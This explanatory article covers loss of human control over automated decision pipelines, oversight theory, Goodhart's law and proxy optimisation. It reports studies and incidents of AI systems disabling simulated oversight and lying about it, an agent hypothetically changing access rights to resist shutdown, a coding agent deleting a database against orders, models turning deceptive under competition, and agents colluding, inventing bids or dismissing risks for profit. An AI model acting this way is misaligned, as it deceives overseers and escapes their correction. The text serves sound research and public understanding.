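# Loss of human control over automated decision pipelines and self-optimising systems

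## What an automated decision pipeline is, and what it means to lose control of one

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of software steps that takes in data, scores or ranks cases, makes decisions and acts on them. People may be involved at some steps or at none. Banks use these pipelines to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, employers to sift applications and public agencies to calculate benefits. A self-optimising system changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow to score better on some measure. A pipeline becomes self-optimising when its makers let it learn from its own results.

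The phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning for such systems. Some writers apply it to any software that ignores an instruction, and others only to events on the scale of human extinction. People who disagree about how likely a loss of control is may have different events in mind.

A hypothetical health insurer that receives 12,000 claims a day illustrates the parts of a pipeline. Intake software reads the forms and bills and turns each claim into a record. A scoring model trained on past claims estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each claim is invalid. A decision rule compares this estimate with two limits that the managers have chosen. The insurer pays claims below the lower limit, refuses those above the upper limit, and sends the rest to six human reviewers. Payment software then transfers the money or sends out the refusal. Once a month the model retrains on the results,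 such as appeals that patients won and payments that later proved mistaken.

A score of 0.85 is a prediction, the upper limit turns it into a decision to refuse the claim, and the letter carries out that decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in this way. The separation matters for control because a different person can intervene at each step. An engineer can repair the model, a manager can move the limit, and a clerk can hold back the letter. The same book describes a loop in which every action produces new data for the next round. For the insurer, this loop occurs through retraining. If a patient with a valid claim never appeals, the refusal may enter the training data as an example of a correct refusal.

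### Where people can stand

A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. If the insurer's six reviewers had to do this for every claim, each would face 2,000 a day, or a little over 14 seconds per claim in an eight-hour shift without a break. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with almost the same pace, in which twelve specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were held to design better screens and did not measure how many mistakes participants missed. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, the insurer's six reviewers can check 288 claims a day, which is 2.4 per cent of the total.

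A person *on the loop* watches while the pipeline pays and refuses claims by itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that the phrase usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to. At the insurer, this person would monitor refusal rates by hospital and have the authority to pull out suspicious batches. A person *over the loop* sets the goals and limits and reviews totals for money paid out, complaints and appeals won. Managers in this role may never see an individual claim.

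Most organisations mix these positions, and each one reveals different errors. A reviewer who sees only one bill at a time can spot a misread figure, while managers who see only district totals can spot that refusals in one district have doubled.

Wilson and colleagues think the loop is a poor metaphor. It comes from remotely operated machinery, where a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to a motor, so a person can be part of an actual circuit. A system that decides about loans or claims usually has no such return path. In offices, being "in the loop" means receiving information without being expected to act on it. The label can therefore mean either being informed or having control, and Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for language that serves mainly to put a system in the best possible light. They accept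 that systems that learn from human feedback contain a true loop, though its purpose is not oversight. In the insurer's case, retraining on a reviewer's correction may lower the scores of similar claims next month, but it does nothing for the patients who were refused today. The three positions are still a useful way to describe where people are placed in a pipeline, but they don't show whether those people can affect what it does.

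### Effective control

People have effective control of a system when they can notice that it is going wrong, understand the problem well enough to correct it, and change or stop the system in time, without unacceptable harm or expense.

Each part of this can fail by itself. Suppose an update to the insurer's intake software swaps the day and month in dates from one group of hospitals. A treatment on 3 November becomes a treatment on 11 March, before the patient's cover began, and the pipeline refuses the claim. Staff may not notice the fault, because their screens show only a rise of a point or two in refusals, which might equally come from a run of bad claims. Examining the model won't help them understand the cause, because it scores the faulty records exactly as it should. If the first successful appeals arrive after 30 days, 360,000 claims will already have gone through. And if the only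 way to stop the fault is to halt everybody's payments while engineers search for it, the managers may reasonably prefer to let it run.

Control in this sense is a capacity, so an organisation can lose it long before anything goes wrong, or still have it while the pipeline causes considerable harm. It comes in degrees, and particular people or groups hold it. The engineers may have control while the managers, the patients or the regulator do not.

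The requirement that correction come in time has the longest history. Norbert Wiener discussed it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). According to the text under the article's title, learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". A machine can be open to human criticism in principle and still finish its work before the criticism arrives. Wiener recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. The argument also applies to machines that are no cleverer than their makers, such as a pipeline that settles 12,000 claims a day when appeals take a month.

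### Two philosophical accounts of control

Philosophers first took up human control of automated systems through the debate about weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaigning organisation Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments and scholars liked the term but still have not agreed on a definition.

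*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this theory to actions that people perform through machines. Its first condition, *tracking*, requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, *tracing*, requires that one can always follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

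Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. The two philosophers argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, since someone may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally more important parts, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. The insurer's pipeline satisfies tracking if valid claims go through and invalid ones do not, for the reasons that make them valid or invalid. A model that refuses claims because a hospital uses an unusual billing format fails this condition even if the refusals often turn out to be right. Tracing holds if somebody, perhaps the manager who chose the limits, can answer for a given refusal.

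Neither condition, as stated, includes time or cost. A pipeline could track the right reasons perfectly this year even if the people running it would have no way to correct it if it drifted next year. It is also somewhat unclear whose reasons count. The tracking condition names the people who design and deploy the system, and the patients are not among them.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin from the overseer instead of the system. Human oversight, broadly, covers the arrangements by which people monitor, question, override or stop a system. The group, which included psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, took its main purpose to be the reduction of risk and asked what a person needs in order to achieve that. Their answer has four parts:

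- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
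- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the interests of everyone the system affects.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much of it a given setting needs.

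A reviewer with 14 seconds per claim probably fails the condition of epistemic access, even if she has authority and goodwill. The four conditions expose this weakness, which the phrase "human in the loop" hides, but they apply to one person at a time. The definition leaves out group responsibility for simplicity, although it allows several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. At the insurer, the engineers have the knowledge and the managers have the authority. Testing each person separately would find nobody effective, even though the organisation might still correct its mistakes if the two groups talk to each other.

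### Loss of control in the safety literature

AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean something far more drastic than a claims department losing control of its decision pipeline. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". A general-purpose system is one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots.

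A footnote in the same chapter distinguishes two forms. In *active* loss of control, AI systems themselves act in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people adopt AI so broadly and rely on it so heavily for decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The chapter covers only the active form, but Bengio and colleagues say that a later section on human autonomy partly covers scenarios similar to the passive form.

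The chapter says that loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. This framework barely applies to an insurer's scoring model, which doesn't plan and has no propensity to evade anybody. The definition also excludes specialised systems, cases where regaining control is merely expensive, and cases where the wrong people are in control. For example, if the company that sold the insurer its model can change it and the insurer cannot, the definition doesn't count this as loss of control, because the seller still controls the model.

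Other official wording sets a much lower threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a 2025 Apollo Research study by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, points out that, read literally, this would cover things that have already happened. In one of its examples, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues thought it unclear whether this covered cases where recovery was possible but difficult and costly. The 2026 wording resolves this by including cases where regaining control is extremely costly.

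To bring order to this, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. From the result they derived three degrees:

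- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure taken from a 2011 United States government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded class and four into the strict class. Because none fell below the line, the paper concludes that deviation does not count as loss of control proper, although some deviations may be early warnings of it.

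The method has a weakness that matters for pipelines. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic figure for both axes. An event that costs *L* dollars receives the score

100 × log₁₀(*L*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

for severity and again for persistence, where 5.5 × 10¹⁴ dollars, or $550 trillion, marks the top of the scale. The $1.4 billion line comes out at 62. Every scenario therefore lands on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a harm that is modest and very hard to stop. The authors concede that economic impact may not be the perfect measure, and they regard the two quantities as near enough equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

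They are not equivalent for the insurer. Suppose its pipeline wrongly refuses 360 valid claims a day, three per cent of the total, at $1,000 each. The damage would be about $131 million a year and would take more than ten years to reach the threshold. Until then, the harm would be too small for the bounded class, but if nobody could find the fault, it would also be too hard to contain to count as deviation, which is by definition easy to contain.

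The study also excludes human disempowerment. The *gradual disempowerment* thesis holds that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Stix and colleagues set such outcomes aside because of their "uncertain nature", as their method needs an outcome with a price. But they also note that control can be lost gradually, so that nobody can identify the moment it was lost. Such scenarios are the least likely to pass a test of concreteness, so their absence from the 12 is little evidence of how much they matter.

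### Five cases

Pilots who leave the moment-to-moment steering to an autopilot still control the aircraft, as long as they can see what it is doing and take over in time. They choose the course and the limits. Liu and Xu describe how autopilots and electronic flight controls changed pilots from direct operators into adjusters of parameters.

Whether a person keeps control depends on the handover from the software, which is much harder in a car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work out the tracking condition for vehicles that either a person or the software can drive, with Tesla's "autopilot" as their example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fatal crash in 2016 in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky. The brake and steering wheel give a driver causal power over the car, but a driver who does not realise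 in time that the software has misread the road has lost control for those seconds.

Suppose a benefits system underpays some disabled claimants, and officials can switch it off only by stopping all payments, which would leave everyone else without rent money. This is a loss of effective control, even though the switch works and nothing resists its use. The definitions disagree about this case. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and on that reading the officials still have causal power. Under the requirement that intervening have bearable consequences, the officials lack effective control, because they would have to inflict on everyone a worse version of the harm they want to end.

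Officials can still control a pipeline that is too disruptive to shut down if they have other ways to intervene, such as paying the affected claimants by hand or going back to last month's version of the software. They have lost control when shutting it down is their only option. Similarly, a power grid is not out of control just because switching it off would be very disruptive.

A reviewer who approves every proposal may still be in control, because the proposals may all have been right. She has lost control if she would not have stopped a bad one, whether because she lacks time or information or because she has slipped into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. This is a small-scale example of the passive form of losing control. The insurer as a whole may still have control if someone else would notice a problem, for example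 from an odd pattern in the monthly totals.

It also makes little sense to blame such a reviewer. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, not how well they oversaw the system. Its results fit Sterz and colleagues' view that a person without causal power or knowledge is not morally responsible. The insurer's files would trace each refusal to a named person, even though that person did not make the decision in any sense that matters.

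**An agent that resists being stopped.** Suppose the insurer replaces its decision rule with an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out steps with software tools. When engineers tell the agent to stop, it changes their access rights. If this prevents them from stopping it, they have lost control under every definition here that doesn't require a minimum amount of damage. This is also the only active case of the five. If the engineers shut the agent down a minute later, its attempt failed and they kept control.

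In the February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues, evidence that AI systems attempt to resist control comes mostly from laboratories. They report that models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. These results indicate what a model may try, but whether it succeeds also depends on the deployment. Bengio and colleagues highlight how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can move money and issue passwords has much more means of resisting than one that can only write scores into a table.

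Remedies for the passive form are also less effective against the active form. More time and better information would help the reviewer who approves everything, but they help less when the system under review can produce the information she relies on.

Suppose the insurer's managers lower the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.5 to save money, knowing that this will refuse thousands of valid claims. They have not lost control, because they know what the pipeline does, understand why, and could quickly reverse the change. Sterz and colleagues would still call this oversight ineffective because the managers lack fitting intentions. The paper's example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The two judgements are compatible because managers can be able to change what a pipeline does and still want it to do harm. Tracking is harder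 to apply. The pipeline responds to the managers' reasons, but it is doubtful that those are the relevant moral ones.

This case is treated separately because the remedies differ. Better monitoring would only help these managers refuse claims more precisely, while the patients need a regulator, a court or another insurer. The distinction is less clear when the managers ask only for lower costs and the monthly retraining leads the system to refuse claims because that is the cheapest way to lower them. Then nobody has chosen to refuse valid claims, and the figures the managers see show only that costs have fallen.

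## How optimisation can leave human welfare out

When the insurer's managers ask only for lower costs, they give the pipeline a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. The managers presumably want a company that pays valid claims, refuses invalid ones and stays solvent. Their accounts record costs daily, but do not record patients who gave up on valid claims.

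An optimising system searches for changes that raise a score. Anything the score leaves out has no weight in that search, so the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain. For example, if patients of small rural clinics rarely appeal, the monthly data will make refusals of their claims look cheap and correct, and the retrained model will refuse more of them. No quantity in the system represents these patients' welfare, so refusals can increase without any hostility towards them.

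*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a fictional insurer's AI system has to make claims processing more efficient. The measures of success are processing time, operating costs, customer retention and market share. Retention will reflect some patients leaving in anger, but none of the four measures records whether the insurer paid what it owed.

This kind of neglect differs from malice because harm is not its aim. A clerk with a grudge might refuse a patient's claim even when refusing costs the company money, whereas the pipeline stops refusing claims once refusals no longer save money. Neglect also differs from ordinary error. If the intake software misreads a $900 bill as $9,000 and the insurer pays it, the system has failed by its own measure, and better software will help. But better software can make neglect worse, because a more accurate cost model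 lets the insurer identify more patients it can refuse cheaply.

A harmful goal can also come from the owner, as when managers knowingly lower the refusal limit to save money. When a system neglects patients without its managers intending it, the managers would object if they saw the files. Managers who see the files and change nothing have chosen to let the neglect continue.

### Goodhart's law

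In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to steer events. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People now use this version to describe several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds.

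*Regressional* Goodhart affects every inexact measure. Suppose the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise. Picking the cases with the highest *M* then favours cases where the noise happens to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. If goal and noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a case that scores 10 on the measure will on average score only 5 on the goal. The effect is fairly harmless, because in this simple case a higher *M* still means a higher *G* on average.

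*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. An insurer may find that patients are happier when it settles claims in two days instead of ten, but it can't infer from this how settling them in two seconds would affect patients.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, satisfied patients file few appeals, so an insurer might take few appeals as a sign of satisfaction, and then lower the number by hiding the appeal form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better.

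*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals. Hospitals may learn which billing codes pass the insurer's model and use those. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the possibly legendary example of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. This distinction matters more for human welfare than the mechanism does.

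### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse when an incomplete goal causes harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and welfare *U* rises with each of them. The person gives a machine a proxy goal that depends on only *J* of these attributes, where *J* < *L*. All the attributes draw on shared resources, which the model represents with a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *s* is the state of the world and *C* rises with every attribute. Once *C*(*s*) reaches 0, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The machine raises the proxy's value step by step until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

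The theorem states that, for any level of welfare *u*, however low, this process eventually takes welfare below *u*. It needs two conditions:

- For every *u*, the set of states that are feasible and have welfare of at least *u* must be compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

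The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states with welfare of at least *u*. Slightly reducing an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources, and using them to increase one that the proxy includes raises the proxy score. The new state now scores higher than every feasible state with welfare of at least *u*, so its own welfare must be below *u*. A machine that maximises the proxy completely will therefore end up in a state with welfare below *u*.

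The guarantee also requires compactness. Without it, one can construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy reaches its maximum while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The result assumes a proxy that never changes and optimisation that never stops, and it holds however clever the machine is and whichever algorithm it uses. It doesn't include an estimate of how long the decline takes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that neither this work nor related studies of Goodhart's law set out to identify which models would be informative about the extinction-level case. The theorem establishes that a collapse follows from certain assumptions, but not whether a claims department or an economy satisfies them.

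### Speed, protection and a misleading start

A small example shows the shape of the decline. Let *s* be the insurer's processing speed and *h* its protection for hard cases, such as patients with rare diseases or incomplete records. Both use the same staff and money, so *s* + *h* = 100. At *h* = 0, the insurer spends nothing of its own on hard cases but keeps existing safeguards. When *h* is negative, it dismantles them, for instance by closing the appeals desk, and spends the savings on speed. Welfare is 20√*s* + *h*, and the proxy is *s* alone.

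| Speed *s* (the proxy) | Protection *h* | Welfare 20√*s* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 900 | −800 | −200 |

The square root represents the diminishing returns of speed. Each additional point of speed adds about 10/√*s* to welfare and always removes one point of protection. The gain is 2 for a loss of 1 at *s* = 25, and the two are equal at *s* = 100. At *s* = 400 the gain is only half a point for a loss of 1, and patients are no better off than if the insurer's pipeline had zero speed.

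The example meets the theorem's first condition. To keep welfare at 100 or more, for instance, *s* has to stay between 0 and 400 and *h* between −300 and 100, which is a bounded range. The second condition depends on how far the insurer can dismantle its safeguards. If *h* could not fall below zero, the pipeline would stop at *s* = 100, which happens to be the best point available.

Suppose that the insurer runs a trial in which speed rises from 25 to 100 and welfare rises by 25 points. An honest auditor would conclude that faster processing is good for patients, which is true over that range, but the trial didn't test speeds above 100, where welfare starts to fall. The decline is also hard to notice at first, because the curve is almost flat near its peak. Welfare is 199 at both *s* = 81 and *s* = 121, so a survey of patients before and after that increase would find no change, even though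 speed had risen by about half.

In practice, the problem would probably take longer to show up in averages, because hard cases are few, their appeals arrive late, and most patients notice only that their money comes sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar curve for a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy covers only the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then drops. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

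### Cost as a stand-in for need

A proxy can also fail in ordinary use, without extreme optimisation. A well-known case comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care programmes meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

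The researchers used the records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large teaching hospital to compare how ill patients with the same risk score were. At the score above which the hospital automatically marked patients for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them. The study estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those marked for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

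The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone, the disparity in chronic conditions shrank by 84 per cent.

This evidence comes from a system in real use, which most research on proxies lacks, although it concerns a single product. The case also differs from the theorem because cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs from the start, whereas the proxy in the speed example works until the system optimises it too far.

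### Training models to win an audience

Sellers and politicians optimise a different proxy, the approval of an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win that approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another language model simulated an audience of twenty people from short biographies, and each person compared two messages at a time and chose one.

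El and Zou tried two training methods. In the simpler one, the model learned to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning that preceded them. In the other, which they call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the source texts and counted the deceptive ones. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50%, in percentage points.

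| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive messages before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

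The paper's abstract pairs these results: a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Only the social media pair comes from a single run. For sales, the gain comes from one training method and the rise in deception from the other. For elections, the two figures come from different models.

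Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the absolute rates are low, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, which suggests that competitive success may not explain the whole effect. Because the comparison is between trained and untrained models, with no model trained on randomly chosen messages, it is hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training.

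El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's product descriptions on human participants, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people. When they replaced the biographies of the simulated audience with demographic profiles, the gains remained and misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18 per cent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

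Research on related tasks partly supports this. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models that bid against each other for work had deception rates above 0.84 when nobody had mentioned deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more but didn't improve their results in single-round bidding. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulated sales. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Training for honesty made the model lie less often. So competitive training can increase deception, but not reliably, and the choice of reward makes a large difference.

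### Agents told to maximise profit

Companies can also set a proxy by writing it into a language model's instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this with eight models, each acting as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. In each trial, a model read one of three documents with an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a reassuring comment from a company expert. Every model completed trials with no stated objective and trials with an instruction that its main objective was to maximise profitability and that it would be judged on both raising needless alarms and missing real risks.

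Over 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. Almost every model mentioned the risk in its reasoning in either condition, but with the profit instruction more of them argued that profitability was a reason to take no further action.

Three of the eight models, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic, hardly reacted, while two others shifted by more than 15 points. In a further experiment with four models, an instruction to maximise efficiency had about the same effect as one to maximise profit, and an instruction to put safety first had none. Because So's documents were deliberately borderline, and a competent reviewer could have gone either way, the study measures how far the models' judgements shifted, not how many mistakes they made. The models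 also gave the risks lower severity ratings, which So takes as evidence that they came to perceive the risks as smaller. But the ratings are part of the models' answers too, and whatever leads a model to advise against telling the board could also lead it to give a lower rating.

Other tests put models under stronger pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) placed 12 models in 40 simulated work settings where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would improve a performance figure. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, and most models had rates of at least 25 per cent. Some models later judged their own conduct unethical. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models that chose a harmful option often described the harm first and then cited the company's targets to justify their choice.

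This neglect differs from the kind in the theorem. The insurer's scoring model has no representation of a patient's suffering, whereas a language model can describe it well and still give it too little weight. Showing such a model more evidence of harm may not change much. But models differed widely in both So's and Li's results, so a profit target doesn't make neglect inevitable.

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the current version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive run in 2026, three models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below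 it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model had invented supplier bids, broken truces and ignored refunds, but adds that a simulation does not prove it would act the same way in a live business.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had described the reverse problem a year earlier. The company's business agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit. One offered happy-hour credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but an agent may treat customers well because it is bad at maximising profit. A weak system's good record is therefore poor evidence of how its stronger successor will behave.

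### When a proxy stays safe to use

Many proxies work well. Fast payment is good for patients over a wide range, and a business that refused to use any imperfect measure could hardly operate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the goal and the measure. Optimisation selects the cases with the highest scores. These are mostly good if large gaps are extremely rare, but if such gaps are fairly common, most of them are cases where the measure is badly wrong.

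When an insurer optimises savings, the largest gaps between savings and patients' welfare are probably among the most expensive claims, such as cancer treatment, where a refusal saves the most money and does the most harm. A proxy is therefore fairly safe where the gap is small and the system stays within the range that people have already checked. A fixed rule with two limits may stay within that range for years, but a pipeline that retrains every month may leave it, and one that alters its own procedures can move even further.

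Evidence about a proxy can also become outdated as models grow more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its results, because the models of 2022 were too weak to deliberately manipulate the measures used to score them.

#### Limits and regular revision

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. In the speed example, a pipeline that stopped at "fast enough", say *s* = 64, would leave patients with a welfare of 196, close to the best possible. However, it is hard to know where to stop before welfare has begun to decline.

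Errors in a constraint on protection do less harm. If the insurer had to keep *h* at 50 or above, the pipeline would stop at *s* = 50 with a welfare of about 191. This floor is much too strict, since the best value of *h* is zero, but it lowers patients' welfare by only nine points, whereas without a floor their welfare can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the machine must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in welfare. They concede that this is hard to achieve, because the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown. The insurer, for example, can protect its appeals desk only if somebody has recognised that the desk matters.

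Regularly revising the goal takes less foresight. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and each time gives the machine a proxy made of the attributes that matter most then. An attribute's importance depends on how much welfare one more unit of resources devoted to it would add. At *s* = 25 the insurer would choose speed, at *s* = 100 it would stop, and at *s* = 400 it would tell the pipeline to restore protection.

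The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes no resources, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes to one in the proxy. If it can cause arbitrary destruction for a tiny gain, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly relative to people's reaction time, and it must not hinder them from changing the proxy.

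If the pipeline gains 25 points of speed a month, reviewers who check monthly will catch it by *s* = 125, where welfare is still almost 199. If it gains 375 points between two reviews, it can go from 25 to 400 before anyone looks, and welfare will have fallen from 175 to 100. Reviewers also need to see welfare itself, because managers who receive only the speed figures would find nothing to revise. Like a constraint, revision therefore works only for people who already have effective control.

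#### Markets and the law

Neglect can also cost money. A company whose system wastes its resources on hollow achievements loses income, and Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models when this restrains the system. Each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent, which can divert an amount *b* from useful work to an activity that only raises a proxy score, such as passing tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, and it diverts capacity up to the point where

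*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*).

The right-hand side is the agent's gain in score from diverting one more unit. The constants *ψ* and *b*₀ set how much weight the agent gives the score and how quickly the gain shrinks as it diverts more. The factor *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits all firms at once.

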